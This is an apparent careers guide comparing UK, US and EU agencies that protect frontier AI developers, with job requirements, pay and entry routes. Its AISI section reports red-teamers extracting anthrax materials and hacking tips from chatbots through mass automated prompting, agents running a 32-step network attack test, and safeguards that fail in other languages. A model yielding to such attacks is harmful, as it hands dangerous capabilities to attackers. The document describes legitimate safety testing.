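NPSA reveals little about individual jobs, so its published advice is the best guide to what its staff do. Personnel security advisers help a company identify the roles in which someone could do the most harm. They advise on checking candidates for those roles, noticing changes in behaviour after hiring, and removing access when people leave. This work covers several of the warning signs in the Ding case. Google might have learned sooner about his post at a Chinese start-up if someone had compared his badge records, which showed him in the office, with evidence that he was abroad.

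Physical security advisers estimate how long each fence, door and lock would delay an intruder, and whether guards could reach the servers first. If a developer rents space in someone else's data centre, the advisers may also have to consider who else has access to it.

A state can also gain access to a company's technology by investing in the company. NPSA and the NCSC publish Secure Innovation, advice for young technology companies that covers investors, staff, suppliers and partners. Founders looking for money may be tempted to show an investor everything, so an adviser would suggest that they first find out who ultimately provides the money, and withhold technical details until the deal is close.

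NPSA can only advise on investment, but ministers can block a deal under the National Security and Investment Act 2021. Buyers must notify the government before taking more than 25 per cent of a company in certain sensitive fields, including AI. The act can cover technology as well as shares, and in 2022 ministers used it to stop the University of Manchester from licensing vision-sensing technology to a Chinese company. Officials in the Investment Security Unit examine the deals. The unit moved from the Cabinet Office to the new Department for Business, Innovation, Science and Trade in July 2026, according to the Cabinet Office's *Machinery of Government changes* (2026). Its work suits people who know both finance and AI, and it is one of the few places in British government where work to protect a developer can lead to a binding order.

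### AISI's testers

In May 2026, AISI had about 100 employees, drawn from intelligence agencies, universities and technology companies. It had £360 million in government funding, according to *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report carried by The Indian Express, which is also the source for the staff figure. AISI is much larger than CAISSI.

Xander Davies, a computer scientist, leads AISI's red team. A reporter watched four experts try to get instructions for making anthrax out of a chatbot. The chatbot refused their various requests, so they used their own algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it gave them a list of materials and a recipe. In another test, the team took about six hours to get hacking tips from OpenAI's newest ChatGPT. The staff tell the developer what they found, and the developer tries to fix it and reports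 back.

The Indian Express reported that AISI has found major gaps in the safeguards of every leading model it has tested. Still, a safeguard that holds for six hours against specialists with their own tools would stop most casual users, and a developer that learns how the specialists got through can make the next attempt harder. But better safeguards do little against a state that has stolen the model's weights.

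Cyber security researchers at AISI design hacking tasks for AI agents and work with engineers to build the computer environments where the agents attempt them. They also help decide which threats to study, according to AISI's *Cyber Security researcher*, and AISI was open to hiring threat intelligence experts for the same team. One AISI test is a 32-step attack on a company network that would take a skilled person about 20 hours. Models from Anthropic and OpenAI could complete it much faster, according to The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026), which carried another part of the New York Times report. A long attack is a better test than separate puzzles because a real intruder has to get through every stage to reach the data.

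Outside AISI, the Alan Turing Institute, Britain's national institute for data science and AI, was recruiting until June 2026 for its Offensive Security Unit, where researchers run experiments and build prototypes. The unit is part of the government's Laboratory for AI Security Research, which also involves the NCSC and AISI. A job there could suit someone who wants to study attacks on AI at a research institute rather than an intelligence agency.

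AISI and the NCSC also work together directly. In September 2025 their staff wrote jointly about programmes that invite outsiders to report ways around a model's safeguards, as software companies already invite reports of ordinary flaws. AISI's testers know how models fail, and the NCSC's staff have years of experience getting companies to accept and fix reported flaws. Transformer cites the partnership as one sign of AISI's influence across government.

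### How long a model's lead lasts

A study by the AI Security Institute (AISI) helps to show how long stolen weights would stay valuable. *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* tested the hacking ability of leading open-weight models and of closed models, whose weights the developer keeps private. It measured the gap between the release dates of models that performed about equally well, as CAISSI did for GLM-5.2.

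The Chinese models GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro performed about as well as closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. Through most of 2025, the gap had been six to ten months. CAISI estimated that GLM-5.2 was about four months behind, which is at the lower end of AISI's latest range.

If the gap stays the same, a thief who copies a model on its release day gets hacking ability that anyone will be able to download four to seven months later. A thief who copies it before release gains more time. This is a reason to guard new and unreleased models most closely, but older models are still worth guarding because they can stay ahead in other fields for longer, and their files may reveal how the developer built them.

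Like CAISI's assessment, the study can't show how the Chinese developers narrowed the gap. It also compares models by their performance on AISI's tasks, so an open model that matches a closed one on those tasks could still do worse against a real company's defences.

### From "Safety" to "Security"

AISI was called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, when the government renamed it the AI Security Institute. The government said it would concentrate on serious risks such as weapons, cyberattacks and crime, and would not work on bias or freedom of speech. AISI also gained a team on criminal misuse and closer ties with the national security agencies. Its chair, Ian Hogarth, said its "focus from the start has been on security", according to UKAuthority's *AI Safety Institute becomes AI Security Institute*. That was largely true of its testing, which had always covered weapons and hacking.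 The renaming mainly made clear to other parts of government, and to applicants, what AISI would not work on.

Michael Birtwhistle of the Ada Lovelace Institute, which studies the social effects of data and AI, was disappointed by the change. The AI Now Institute, a US research organisation critical of large technology companies, warned in its *AI Now Statement on the UK AI Safety Institute transition* that superficial checks in the name of security could approve systems before they were ready. It wanted evaluators to be insulated from partnerships with industry.

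AISI is open to that criticism because it helps developers fix the models it judges and needs their goodwill to see the next one. But its staff have publicly reported weaknesses in the products of companies they work with, which they would have avoided if they were only trying to please those companies. The change probably helped to protect AI from hostile states, since the intelligence agencies know things about attackers that AISI's researchers could not learn from testing models. However, working more closely with those agencies may also limit how much AISI can publish.

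### Three directors in a year

In September 2025 Adam Beaumont, GCHQ's former chief AI officer, replaced Oliver Ilott as head of AISI. Transformer's *UK AISI hires ex-GCHQ AI chief as interim director* took the appointment as a sign that AISI would focus on national security and work more closely with the intelligence agencies. Hersey (2025), in *UK AI Security Institute appoints intelligence agency official as director*, saw it as a further step away from safety. Both articles drew large conclusions from an interim appointment. Beaumont stayed for less than a year, and the institute had chosen its direction before he arrived.

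He returned to GCHQ in August 2026, and Henry de Zoete became the institute's director. De Zoete is a technology founder and government adviser who helped set up the institute, according to UKTN's *AI Security Institute adds new executives to top team* (2026). Nate Burnikell, a career civil servant, joined as chief strategy officer. At the end of September, Jade Leung stepped back as chief technology officer for personal reasons and became vice-chair, according to the Cabinet Office's *Dr Jade Leung appointed Vice-Chair of the AI Security Institute* (2026).

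These changes came soon after Burnham abolished AISI's parent, the Department for Science, Innovation and Technology, in July. AISI moved to the Cabinet Office, which supports the prime minister. According to Raconteur's *Does Burnham's AI gamble risk UK tech ambition?*, Hogarth warned that civil servants leave when governments reorganise them at random. Such losses would harm AISI more than most bodies, because its testers can easily find work at the companies they test.

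The move seems to have brought AISI closer to the prime minister. At the end of November he asked it to publish a letter briefing him on the risks of AI, *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute* (de Zoete and Burnikell, 2026). According to The Straits Times, the institute wrote that AI could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control it, though it was highly uncertain about this. It also found no reliable evidence that current safety techniques would be adequate for much more capable systems. Burnham used the letter to call for an international agreement. The latest budget set aside £500 million for several purposes, including cyber defence and tests of frontier AI.

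A new recruit may therefore spend more time on models that escape their developers' control, and less on foreign spies, than the word "security" suggests. But many of the controls used to restrain a model also hinder thieves.

### Testing without a right of access

AISI has no legal right to see models, so it depends on the goodwill of developers, most of which are American and have more to fear from the US government than from the British one. The lack of a legal right seemed to matter little in April 2026, when AISI was the only government body outside the United States with access to Anthropic's Mythos and released its findings six days after Anthropic announced the model. By the autumn, Anthropic was withholding Mythos 5.1 at the US government's request.

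Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026), in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, credit AISI with finding dozens of vulnerabilities in models before release, but say its access is under threat. They argue that it can prove its value in ways that don't depend on its relationships with frontier developers. For example, AISI can study open-weight models without anyone's permission. It can also test closed models once they are on sale, but by then someone may already be exploiting a weakness, and the developer has less reason to delay anything to fix it.

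Burnham has offered developers independent evaluation by AISI and has offered other countries AISI's expertise. The recipients can decline these offers, but if more governments relied on AISI's results, developers would have a stronger commercial reason to give it access.

### Allied agencies

Most allied countries have few frontier developers to protect, and so few jobs of this kind. Like the NCSC, the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security and the Australian Cyber Security Centre are part of their countries' signals intelligence agencies. Both endorsed the 2023 guidelines, and in 2024 they joined the NSA, CISA and the NCSC in publishing advice on deploying AI systems securely. Someone who joins either centre will probably work on cyber security in general, with AI as one of several subjects.

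The Indian Express reported that Australia, Canada, France, India, Japan and Singapore also have institutes similar to AISI. They mostly test models and write guidance. Singapore's institute has led joint tests with other countries of how well safeguards work in different languages. This matters to developers because a model that refuses a dangerous request in English may answer it in another language, and a small institute with speakers of that language can detect this.

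The EU AI Office, part of the European Commission, is a stronger option for someone who wants legal powers. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most capable general-purpose models to provide adequate cyber security for the models and the buildings and equipment they run on. Since August 2026 the Commission has been able to demand documents, test models and fine developers up to 3 per cent of their worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. The office has hired technology specialists, lawyers and policy officers since 2024. The specialists evaluate models and check what developers have told the office about their risks. They also have to decide what counts as adequate protection against attacks by a state, and a developer that disagrees can take the Commission to court.

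## Judging how much a post can achieve

The same engineer could achieve very different things in different bodies. At the EU AI Office she could help to force a developer to improve its security, while at CAISSI she could only recommend it. Five questions help to compare posts:

- Does the body see intelligence on attackers? Staff who know which states are trying to get in, and how, can tell a developer what to fix first.
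- Do developers let it in? People who never see a company's models or systems can give it only general advice.
- Can it compel anything? If it can't, a developer is free to ignore a finding that would be expensive to act on.
- Has it money and staff? A small team may have to test one model and skip the next.
- Can it report unwelcome findings? A warning achieves little if the tester's superiors can bury it.

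The table gives answers as of early December 2026.

| Body | Sees intelligence on attackers | Developers let it in | Can compel | Money and staff | Can report unwelcome findings |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Security Center (now Super Intelligence Security Center) | Yes: it can use the NSA's own intercepts | Partly: partnerships are new and voluntary | No: developers may refuse its advice | Unclear: the agency is huge, but the centre's budget is secret | Partly: it can tell officials and Congress in secret |
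| CAISSI | Partly: it tests with classified material but collects no intelligence | Yes: five leading developers have signed agreements | No: it can only recommend | No: it has about $15 million and no permanent head | Mostly no: the White House halted its public assessments |
| CISA | Partly: it sees attacks on civilian networks | Partly: mainly when a victim asks for help | Partly: its directives bind federal civilian agencies | Partly: it has a large budget but lost almost 30 per cent of its staff | Partly: it publishes warnings, under a politically appointed leadership |
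| FBI | Yes: it runs counterintelligence cases | Partly: mostly after a suspected crime | Yes: it can use warrants and make arrests | Unclear: no public figure for AI cases | Partly: courts test its evidence, but only if prosecutors bring charges |
| NCSC | Yes: it is part of GCHQ | Partly: companies choose to ask | No: it advises | Unclear: AI developers compete with hospitals and ministries for its time | Partly: it publishes warnings but must protect GCHQ's secrets |
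| NPSA | Yes: it is part of MI5 | Partly: companies choose to ask | No: it advises | Unclear: it reveals little about its staff | Partly: it can warn a company privately |
| AISI | Partly: it works with the NCSC and hires from intelligence agencies | Partly: most leading developers do, but Anthropic withheld Mythos 5.1 | No: it has no right to see models | Yes: about 100 staff and £360 million | Yes: it has publicly criticised the safeguards of companies it works with |
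| EU AI Office | No: it has no intelligence service | Yes: the law gives it access | Yes: it can demand documents and impose fines | Unclear: it has been hiring since 2024 | Yes: it can act on a finding, and a court can review the result |

No single body does well on every question. The FBI has both intelligence and legal powers, but it usually gets involved after a suspected theft. The EU AI Office can act earlier, but its staff may have to judge a developer's defences without knowing who is attacking them.

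Some of these answers could change soon. In November two congressmen, Josh Gottheimer and Mike Lawler, introduced the American AI Security Act, which would require developers to give the NSA access to powerful models before release. The NSA would have 30 days to review a model and could get 30 more. According to MeriTalk's *Gottheimer Pushes Mandatory AI Reviews, CISA Resources*, a developer would generally have to follow the NSA's recommendations before deploying the model. If the government missed its deadline, the developer could deploy it anyway. The reviews would cover what a model can do for attackers, so even this bill would not let the NSA order a developer to improve the security of its weights.

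CISA may also recover some of its capacity. Senate appropriators have proposed about $2.68 billion and staffing protections for the agency in fiscal 2027. A House bill, the BRIDGE AI Act, would let CISA test a program for bringing in AI specialists from national laboratories, universities and companies, according to ExecutiveGov's *House Republicans Introduce Bills to Address AI Cyberthreats*.

### CAISSI and AISI compared

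CAISI and AISI do similar work with clearly different resources. CAISI, the American centre, received $10 million in fiscal 2026, as it had in each of the two previous years, according to FedScoop's *CAISI would benefit from more resources, OSTP director tells lawmakers*. Transformer puts the 2026 total at about $15 million, including half of a $10 million loan from a federal technology fund.

The Associated Press's *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting* puts the budget of the US centre, CAISI, at about one-eighth of AISI's, while Transformer reports that AISI's is almost six times as large. The figures differ mainly over whether the loan is counted. Both imply that AISI gets $80 million to $90 million a year, so its £360 million probably covers several years. Transformer also reports that AISI has more than three times as many staff, so if AISI has about 100 people, CAISI has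 roughly 30.

| | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|
| Yearly funding | $10 million, or about $15 million with the loan | About $80 million to $90 million |
| Staff | Roughly 30 | About 100 |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in OpenAI's GPT-5.6 system card | None | Several |
| Vulnerabilities credited to it in Anthropic's Mythos and Fable system card | None | Several |

A system card is the safety document that a developer publishes with a new model. Transformer's counts favour AISI, but two cards are a small sample. If findings were proportional to staff numbers, CAISI would have about one for every three of AISI's, and could easily have none in two cards. The count also favours teams that look for ways around a model's safeguards. A team that measures how well a model can hack may do useful work without finding any vulnerability in the model.

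There is some evidence that developers value CAISSI. OpenAI urged the administration to preserve the centre's power and called for it to get more resources, according to *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal report carried by Hindustan Times. Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, said the centre was capable of sophisticated testing. OpenAI may also have had a selfish reason to support it, because the centre can't delay a release, while security officials might.

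### Who decided on Mythos, Fable and GPT-5.6

CAISSI had its best chance to influence policy in 2026, when the Trump administration restricted three American models. The government made Anthropic suspend all foreign nationals' access to Mythos 5 and Fable 5, including those in the United States. OpenAI limited public access to GPT-5.6 after talks with the administration.

The Commerce Department, which includes CAISSI, formally made the decision on Anthropic's models, but Transformer describes it as the outcome of a struggle for influence among people close to the president, including his former AI adviser David Sacks, his chief of staff Susie Wiles and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent. CAISSI's staff seem to have tested the model days before it went offline. The centre's director, Chris Fall, reportedly received a briefing on the model's technical abilities and later held technical meetings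 with Anthropic. Even so, Transformer concluded that the tests had little influence on the result. Bessent and Wiles later pressed the Commerce Department to help reopen access. Transformer says the centre also played only a minor part in delaying and then approving GPT-5.6.

This account relies partly on unnamed sources, and an outsider can't rule out that a test result changed somebody's mind in private. But the officials in the discussions did not have to follow the centre's advice or explain why they rejected it. An applicant who wants to influence such decisions should therefore ask who receives the team's findings and ask for an example of a decision those findings changed.

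Five Democratic senators wrote to the administration on 3 August to complain about an "ad hoc and unpredictable approach". In their letter, quoted in MeriTalk's *Senate Democrats Seek Answers on White House AI Model Oversight*, they warned that customers might turn to Chinese models if a secret government process could suddenly cut off American ones. They asked for an unclassified explanation of the policy, with a classified annex if necessary, and wanted Congress to set the rules in law.

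### The halt to publication and the move to the White House

In June 2026 Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, and other officials told CAISI to stop publishing assessments while the administration carried out its new executive order. The centre could continue testing and working with other agencies. According to the Hindustan Times, some officials thought Cairncross and his allies wanted more control over model evaluation. White House officials had also ordered the removal of CAISI's May announcement of new testing agreements.

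Sacks and other White House advisers warned instead that overzealous testing by any agency could slow down new products. That is a reason to limit delays, but not for the centre to stop publishing results on models already on sale.

The halt lasted for months. NIST released the GLM-5.2 assessment in July, but in August Congress began asking why the reports had stopped, and in November the Associated Press reported that the centre was still not publishing its research. The centre had no permanent leader either. The White House had removed Collin Burns as director within days of his appointment in April, and his replacement resigned after a few months. The head of NIST was also running the centre.

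On 12 October The Information reported that the administration planned to move three senior CAISSI officials to the White House. They would report to Cairncross and to Michael Kratsios, the president's science adviser, according to a Reuters summary carried by CNA. A White House official said poor coordination with the Commerce Department had shown that the centre's leaders needed to be closer to where the administration makes decisions. A senior Commerce official said Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick had himself invited Kratsios and Cairncross to help manage the centre six months earlier.

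By November the change seemed to be under way, at least informally. Two former officials told the Associated Press that staff had recently been asked to report to a White House office. The move could solve the problem that the Mythos decision revealed, since officials are more likely to listen to an expert who works in the same building. However, it could also take about three senior people from a centre of about 30. Cairncross, who had helped to stop the centre's reports, would be one of their new managers.

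### The bill to put CAISSI in statute

No law requires the government to keep CAISI, so a president could close it or give its work to another agency. H.R. 9363, the AI Security and Innovation Act, would give the centre a legal basis and rename it the Center for AI Security and Innovation. The House science committee approved the bill unanimously on 25 June 2026. The bill would authorise $20 million a year from fiscal 2027 to 2032, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026).

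The bill's sponsor, Representative Jay Obernolte, called that amount "insufficient". He offered an amendment to raise it to $100 million, then withdrew the amendment because nobody yet knew how much the centre needed. He also withdrew an amendment to remove a limit on the number of "critical technical experts" the centre could hire. The committee had little room to raise the amount because House appropriators had set a ceiling of $20 million, according to Transformer.

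At a hearing in July, Kratsios agreed that the centre needed more resources. He wanted to attract talented people for short "tours of duty" in government, but said it was hard to hire testers who could earn more in the private sector. FedScoop reported that Zoe Lofgren, the committee's senior Democrat, would have supported the increase to $100 million.

| Funding level | Amount a year | Compared with AISI |
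|---|---|---|
| Fiscal 2026 appropriation | $10 million | About one-eighth |
| Committee's bill | $20 million | About a quarter |
| Obernolte's withdrawn amendment | $100 million | Slightly more |

Authorisation only permits Congress to provide the money, and appropriators must still do so each year. The bill would not require developers to accept tests or officials to follow the results. But it would make the centre harder to abolish, which might help to attract staff. It would also require a study of whether the centre should leave NIST and whether it needs more powers. Some members of Congress have discussed moving the centre to the Energy, State or Defense Department, partly because the Commerce Department's duty to promote growth could conflict with finding faults in American products.

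By 17 September the House had not voted on the bill. Obernolte hoped to combine it with related bills for a vote in December, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026). If it doesn't pass before the new Congress starts in January, its supporters will have to introduce it again. Democrats will then control both chambers, according to *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026). That may help the funding, given Lofgren's support, but an applicant shouldn't count on the money when accepting a post.

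### The case for working in government

According to RAND's experts, governments know about many attacks that never become public. The main argument for these jobs is that a warning about such an attack may arrive late or go to the wrong person if nobody in government understands how AI companies work.

Gottheimer similarly argues that outside testing organisations can help developers but lack the capacity and security clearances to replace government reviews. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights and technology organisation, questions what is left for government testers to do if companies set up their own evaluation teams or hire outside firms. One advantage of CAISI is its access to classified information and to experts from other agencies. Its independence is a weaker advantage, because a developer that dislikes the results can stop cooperating with CAISI, just as it can end an outside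 firm's contract.

Nguyen and Horowitz, in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right*, consider how the June memorandum, NSPM-11, might work in practice. Vinh Nguyen, formerly the NSA's chief responsible AI officer, points out that national security agencies depend on AI that they did not build and can't replicate. He describes sharing threat intelligence and fighting distillation as part of what the government offers developers in return for reliable systems. This dependence gives the agencies a reason to help developers whichever party is in power. It may also lead them to put the systems they buy first, while a developer worries just as much about a model it hasn't released.

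### The case against

Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal research and advocacy organisation, says the administration is treating model safety as a national security matter that calls for secrecy. He worries that this overshadows privacy, consumer protection and civil rights, and wants officials to publicly explain decisions that affect everyone. The White House has given him more reason to worry. In September it reached an agreement with the Protect Democracy Project, which had sued for records about the voluntary testing framework, but it then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

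Some secrecy is unavoidable, since a public list of unfixed flaws would help attackers. But officials could protect the details and still explain the policy by giving an unclassified answer with a classified annex, as the senators requested. AISI already publishes results about safeguards without the exact prompts that would let anyone repeat its attacks. CAISI did much the same until June, so the halt in publishing looks more like a political choice than a requirement of the work.

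Caroline Siegel Singh of the Federation of American Scientists says she hopes for nonpartisan or bipartisan experts who serve the public. Critics of the White House move fear that officials could alter or mute findings to please the technology industry. Horowitz, a former Pentagon official, doubts more broadly whether people will trust this White House to follow its own rules on responsible AI. Others told the Associated Press that closeness to Trump could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. They are probably right, but a prominent centre is only useful if its findings reach decision-makers unchanged. A candidate could ask whether staff may record a disagreement in writing, and who can edit a report after the testers finish it.

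The hardest objection to answer is that protecting American developers also protects the American lead in an AI race. The president has said his new Super Intelligence Force will keep the United States dominant in AI. Corin Katzke and Gideon Futerman argue in *The Manhattan Trap* (2024) that racing to build superintelligence is self-defeating. If superintelligence would give its owner a decisive military advantage, they say, rivals have a strong reason to attack before the leader builds it, and the leader has a strong reason to neglect safety. On this view, a government analyst who helps preserve the lead could make a dangerous race worse.

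The best reply is that poor security makes a race harder to slow down. A developer that spends six extra months making a model safe loses more if a rival can steal the model and release it during those months. Theft also puts dangerous models in more hands, and the thieves may not sign any agreement that governments reach. This reply holds only if developers and governments use some of the time that security gives them, and a security analyst has little say in whether they do. Someone who finds the objection persuasive may prefer AISI to an agency whose mission is national advantage, because the British government has offered AISI's expertise to other countries.

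### An invented example: one candidate, three offers

Erin Maddox is an invented candidate. She tests companies' networks by attacking them, has American and British citizenship, and wants to stop hostile states from stealing model weights. She has offers from the NSA's Super Intelligence Security Center, CAISSI's Agent Security team and AISI's red team. She gives each post two points for each yes, one for each partial yes and none for each no.

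| Question | NSA | CAISSI | AISI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sees intelligence on attackers | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Developers let it in | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Can compel anything | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Has money and staff | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Can report unwelcome findings | 1 | 0 | 2 |
| Total | 5 | 3 | 6 |

AISI comes first if every question counts equally. But Maddox cares most about theft by states, so she counts the question about intelligence on attackers three times. The NSA then gets 9 points, AISI 8 and CAISI 5. A one-point gap is much too small to decide between the NSA and AISI, especially as she had to guess the NSA's score for money and staff.

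She therefore asks the NSA manager how much of the team's time goes to frontier developers. If the team spends half its time on them, she has a good reason to choose the NSA. If it spends nearly all its time on defence contractors, she lowers the NSA post's score for access to zero, which makes the two posts' total scores equal. She also asks AISI how many models it received before release in the past six months, and whether her team would ever test a developer's own network. If the team only tests models, the job may not suit her aim, even if the institute is well funded.

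CAISI ranks last on these scores, but Maddox doesn't rule it out. One more tester would increase its staff of 30 by about 3 per cent, compared with 1 per cent at AISI, so her work might make more difference there. If Congress provided $100 million and the White House let the centre publish again, she would raise two of its scores from zero to two, bringing its unweighted total to 7, the highest of the three. She asks the manager which of the team's findings from the past year a developer acted on, and whether the team will still report to the Commerce Department when she starts.

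## Getting hired: skills, routes and pay

Most US agencies fill these posts through public job notices, so past notices are the best guide to who has a realistic chance of being hired. On 3 February 2026 CAISSI, then called CAISI, advertised two posts that suit quite different candidates. The NSA also advertised for mathematicians, who could join either its research staff or its AI Security Center.

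### What the notices required

The table compares NIST's *Senior Cyber Offense Specialist* (2026) and NIST's *Research Engineer/Scientist, Agent Security* (2026) with the NSA notice.

| | CAISSI cyber specialist | CAISSI agent security researcher | NSA mathematician |
|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | A year of advanced hacking work, such as finding flaws, writing exploits or reverse engineering | A year in building AI software, machine learning research or cyber security | 2 to 6 years for the senior grade, 5 to 9 for the expert grade; fewer with a higher degree |
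| Degree | Computer science, or 30 semester hours of maths, statistics and computing | None | A technical degree with 24 semester hours of advanced maths |
| Citizenship | US | US | US |
| Clearance | Current TS/SCI | None listed | Background investigation and polygraph |
| Grade | ZP-IV or ZP-V | ZP-IV or ZP-V | Senior or Expert |
| Salary | $121,785 to $197,200 | $121,785 to $197,200 | $132,751 to $197,200 |

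ZP is NIST's own pay scale. Most federal agencies use the General Schedule (GS), which has 15 grades. For ZP-IV, NIST wanted a year of experience at the GS-12 level, roughly that of a specialist who works without close supervision. For ZP-V, it wanted a year at the GS-14 level. Experience at a company counted, and so did unpaid work.

The clearance rule excluded far more people than the degree rule. NIST would not consider anyone for the cyber post without a current TS/SCI clearance, because the work required classified intelligence from the start. This favoured people leaving the military, an intelligence agency or a defence contractor. A hacker from a bank without a clearance could not have applied, but might have qualified for the Agent Security team, where NIST accepted experience in finding or fixing security flaws.

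None of the three posts offers much job security at first. NIST could extend the CAISSI appointments for up to four years. The NSA has a two-year trial period, or one year for eligible veterans, and CAISSI recruits may have to serve a one-year trial. At the end of the trial, recruits lose their jobs unless the agency certifies in writing that keeping them "advances the public interest". Someone leaving a stable company job may want to ask who makes that decision and how often they refuse.

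AISI's cyber security researcher job is the closest British match to the CAISSI cyber post. AISI advertised technical posts in 2025 at about £65,000 to £145,000 a year, depending on seniority. It looked for practical experience, such as testing companies' networks or designing hacking competitions, and did not require a particular degree. Civil service rules let AISI hire Irish and many Commonwealth citizens as well as British ones, while GCHQ requires British citizenship for NCSC posts. Both organisations vet their recruits.

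### Skills to bring and skills to learn

Employers want people who can find a weakness and explain why it matters. NIST required even its hackers to have written reports or given briefings on what a flaw would let an attacker do. For the higher grade, they also had to be able to explain the "so what" to senior officials. An applicant who has only reported findings to other engineers would benefit from practising writing for people who don't code.

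Programming is also a common requirement. Agent security researchers write the software that runs their tests, and the NSA preferred mathematicians with significant programming experience, for instance in Python. Statistics matters too, because a team that tests a model 50 times has to know whether a difference between two scores could be due to chance.

People who know both AI and hacking are scarce, according to interviews for *Building AI Surge Capacity*, a November 2025 report by the Institute for Law & AI. One interviewee said the cyber agencies had an acute shortage of staff who could manage projects that combine the two. A security engineer who learns to train and test a small model will therefore stand out, as will an AI researcher who learns how intruders move through a network.

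Applicants can learn some of this after they are hired. NSA's *AI Engineer* (2026) was open to beginners, with pay starting at $87,362. Some recruits join a three-year programme in which they take courses and work in a number of offices for several months each. According to USAJOBS, the federal jobs site, CISA has advertised GS-9 and GS-11 jobs that involve writing guidance on malware and software flaws. DHS has advertised for threat hunters at GS-11 to GS-13 who follow established procedures with guidance from senior staff. These jobs rarely involve frontier developers, but people in them learn the methods they would need for a later post at a developer or the NSA.

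### Pay compared with AI companies

All three American job notices listed a top salary of $197,200. Software engineers at AI companies have median pay of more than $500,000, according to *Building AI Readiness in the U.S. Government*, a brief from the America First Policy Institute, an advocacy group close to the Trump administration. A CAISSI recruit would earn about a quarter of that median at the bottom of the salary range and about 39 per cent at the top.

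That comparison is inexact because the company figure covers software engineers rather than security staff and comes from Levels.fyi, where employees report their own pay, usually including shares. For security engineers, Anthropic and OpenAI often advertised base salaries of roughly $300,000 to $400,000 in 2025, plus shares. The best-paid federal specialist would earn between half and two-thirds of that base salary. The gap is smaller for security engineers than for AI researchers, but it can still determine where someone can afford to live.

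Applicants can sometimes negotiate pay. Agencies may pay bonuses of up to 25 per cent of salary, or 50 per cent with approval from the Office of Personnel Management (OPM), the government's personnel agency. An engineer on $180,000 who received a 25 per cent bonus would make $225,000. Total pay for most staff could not exceed $250,600 in 2025, though OPM can lift the limit for critical posts. The White House told agencies in NSPM-11 to use their special hiring and pay powers for technical AI staff, so an applicant can reasonably ask the hiring manager which ones the agency has used.

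Advertised ranges can also understate pay. CISA's *Supervisory IT Cybersecurity Specialist (INFOSEC) Job* (2026) listed $126,384 to $164,301 for a GS-15 post in Florida or Virginia. Those figures match the basic national scale, to which the government adds a percentage for the local cost of labour. A recruit near Washington would therefore probably earn more than advertised.

### Entry routes

Direct hire is usually the best route for an experienced applicant, but a student or someone who works for another employer may have better options. The table gives the usual terms.

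| Route | Whom it suits | Length | Pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct hire | Experienced specialists, and some beginners at CISA | Up to four years at CAISSI; permanent at CISA | Federal salary |
| Scholarship for Service | Students of cyber security | Up to three years of study, then equal time in government | Tuition, plus $27,000 or $37,000 a year while studying |
| US Tech Force | Technologists who want a short spell in government | One to two years | Federal salary |
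| Military reserve | People who want to keep a civilian job | Usually one weekend a month and two weeks a year | Military pay for days served |
| Guest research | Academics and recent PhDs | Varies | Usually through a university or research body |
| Policy fellowship | Researchers who want to learn how government works | Usually one to two years | Stipend |
| Intergovernmental Personnel Act | Staff of universities, non-profits and federally funded research centres | Two years, with up to two more | Negotiable between the two employers |
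| Industry 100 | Employees of companies in Britain | From one day a month to one day a week | The company keeps paying |

Under direct-hire authority, an agency can choose a qualified person without scoring and ranking every applicant, and veterans don't get their usual preference. OPM has allowed direct hire for technical AI roles until 2028, according to the America First Policy Institute. CISA has used it at many levels, including for GS-13 and GS-14 posts in its Cybersecurity Division. Direct hire shortens selection but not the wait for a clearance.

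The National Science Foundation runs Scholarship for Service through participating universities. Students who don't complete their government service may have to repay the scholarship as a loan. This became a serious risk in 2025, when agencies cut hiring and many graduates struggled to find a qualifying job. Students can ask the university how many of its latest graduates found qualifying jobs and how long it took. The NSA offers paid summer internships at its Maryland headquarters, for which students need a Top Secret clearance and a polygraph.

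OPM announced the US Tech Force in December 2025, with about 1,000 fellows in each cohort. The program received more than 35,000 expressions of interest in the first month, or about 35 for every place, though many may never have led to an application. Agencies pay the fellows, but the America First Policy Institute wants Congress to cover a third of their salaries at a cost of $50 million, which implies an average salary of about $150,000. Most large agencies would get a team of 30 to 40. Many fellows will build ordinary government software, so someone who wants to protect AI developers should find out which agency and team they would join before accepting.

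Military service can lead to the NSA, where many staff are in uniform, but recruits have little control over where the military sends them. Reservists keep their civilian jobs. In 2025 the US Army Reserve commissioned four technology executives, including one from OpenAI, as lieutenant colonels and expected them to serve about 120 hours a year. A reservist who works for an AI developer brings current knowledge but also has a stake in how the government treats that developer and its rivals.

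Researchers can work with NIST without becoming federal employees. NIST's *Express Interest in Working With CAISI*, published in December 2025, offered guest research and collaborations with non-profits as well as jobs. George Washington University's *PREP Research Associate* (2026) was an advertisement for a senior researcher on AI in cyber security, who would work with NIST staff under an agreement with the university. Policy fellowships, such as the one run by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, are better for learning how agencies make decisions than for hands-on security work.

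### Staff on loan

Under the Intergovernmental Personnel Act, a university or non-profit can lend an employee to a federal agency. The employee must have worked there for at least 90 days. The two sides negotiate who pays, so a university could keep paying the full salary, and a charity could cover the university's costs. The person can lead a project but can't supervise federal staff, and the loan ends if they leave the employer that lent them. Arranging a loan usually takes three to six months, and sometimes a year.

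For-profit companies can't use this law, so it excludes most people who have protected a frontier model while working for its developer. LawAI thought OpenAI might qualify because part of it is a non-profit, but that probably depends on which part employs the person. The Defense Department has a separate exchange programme for company staff.

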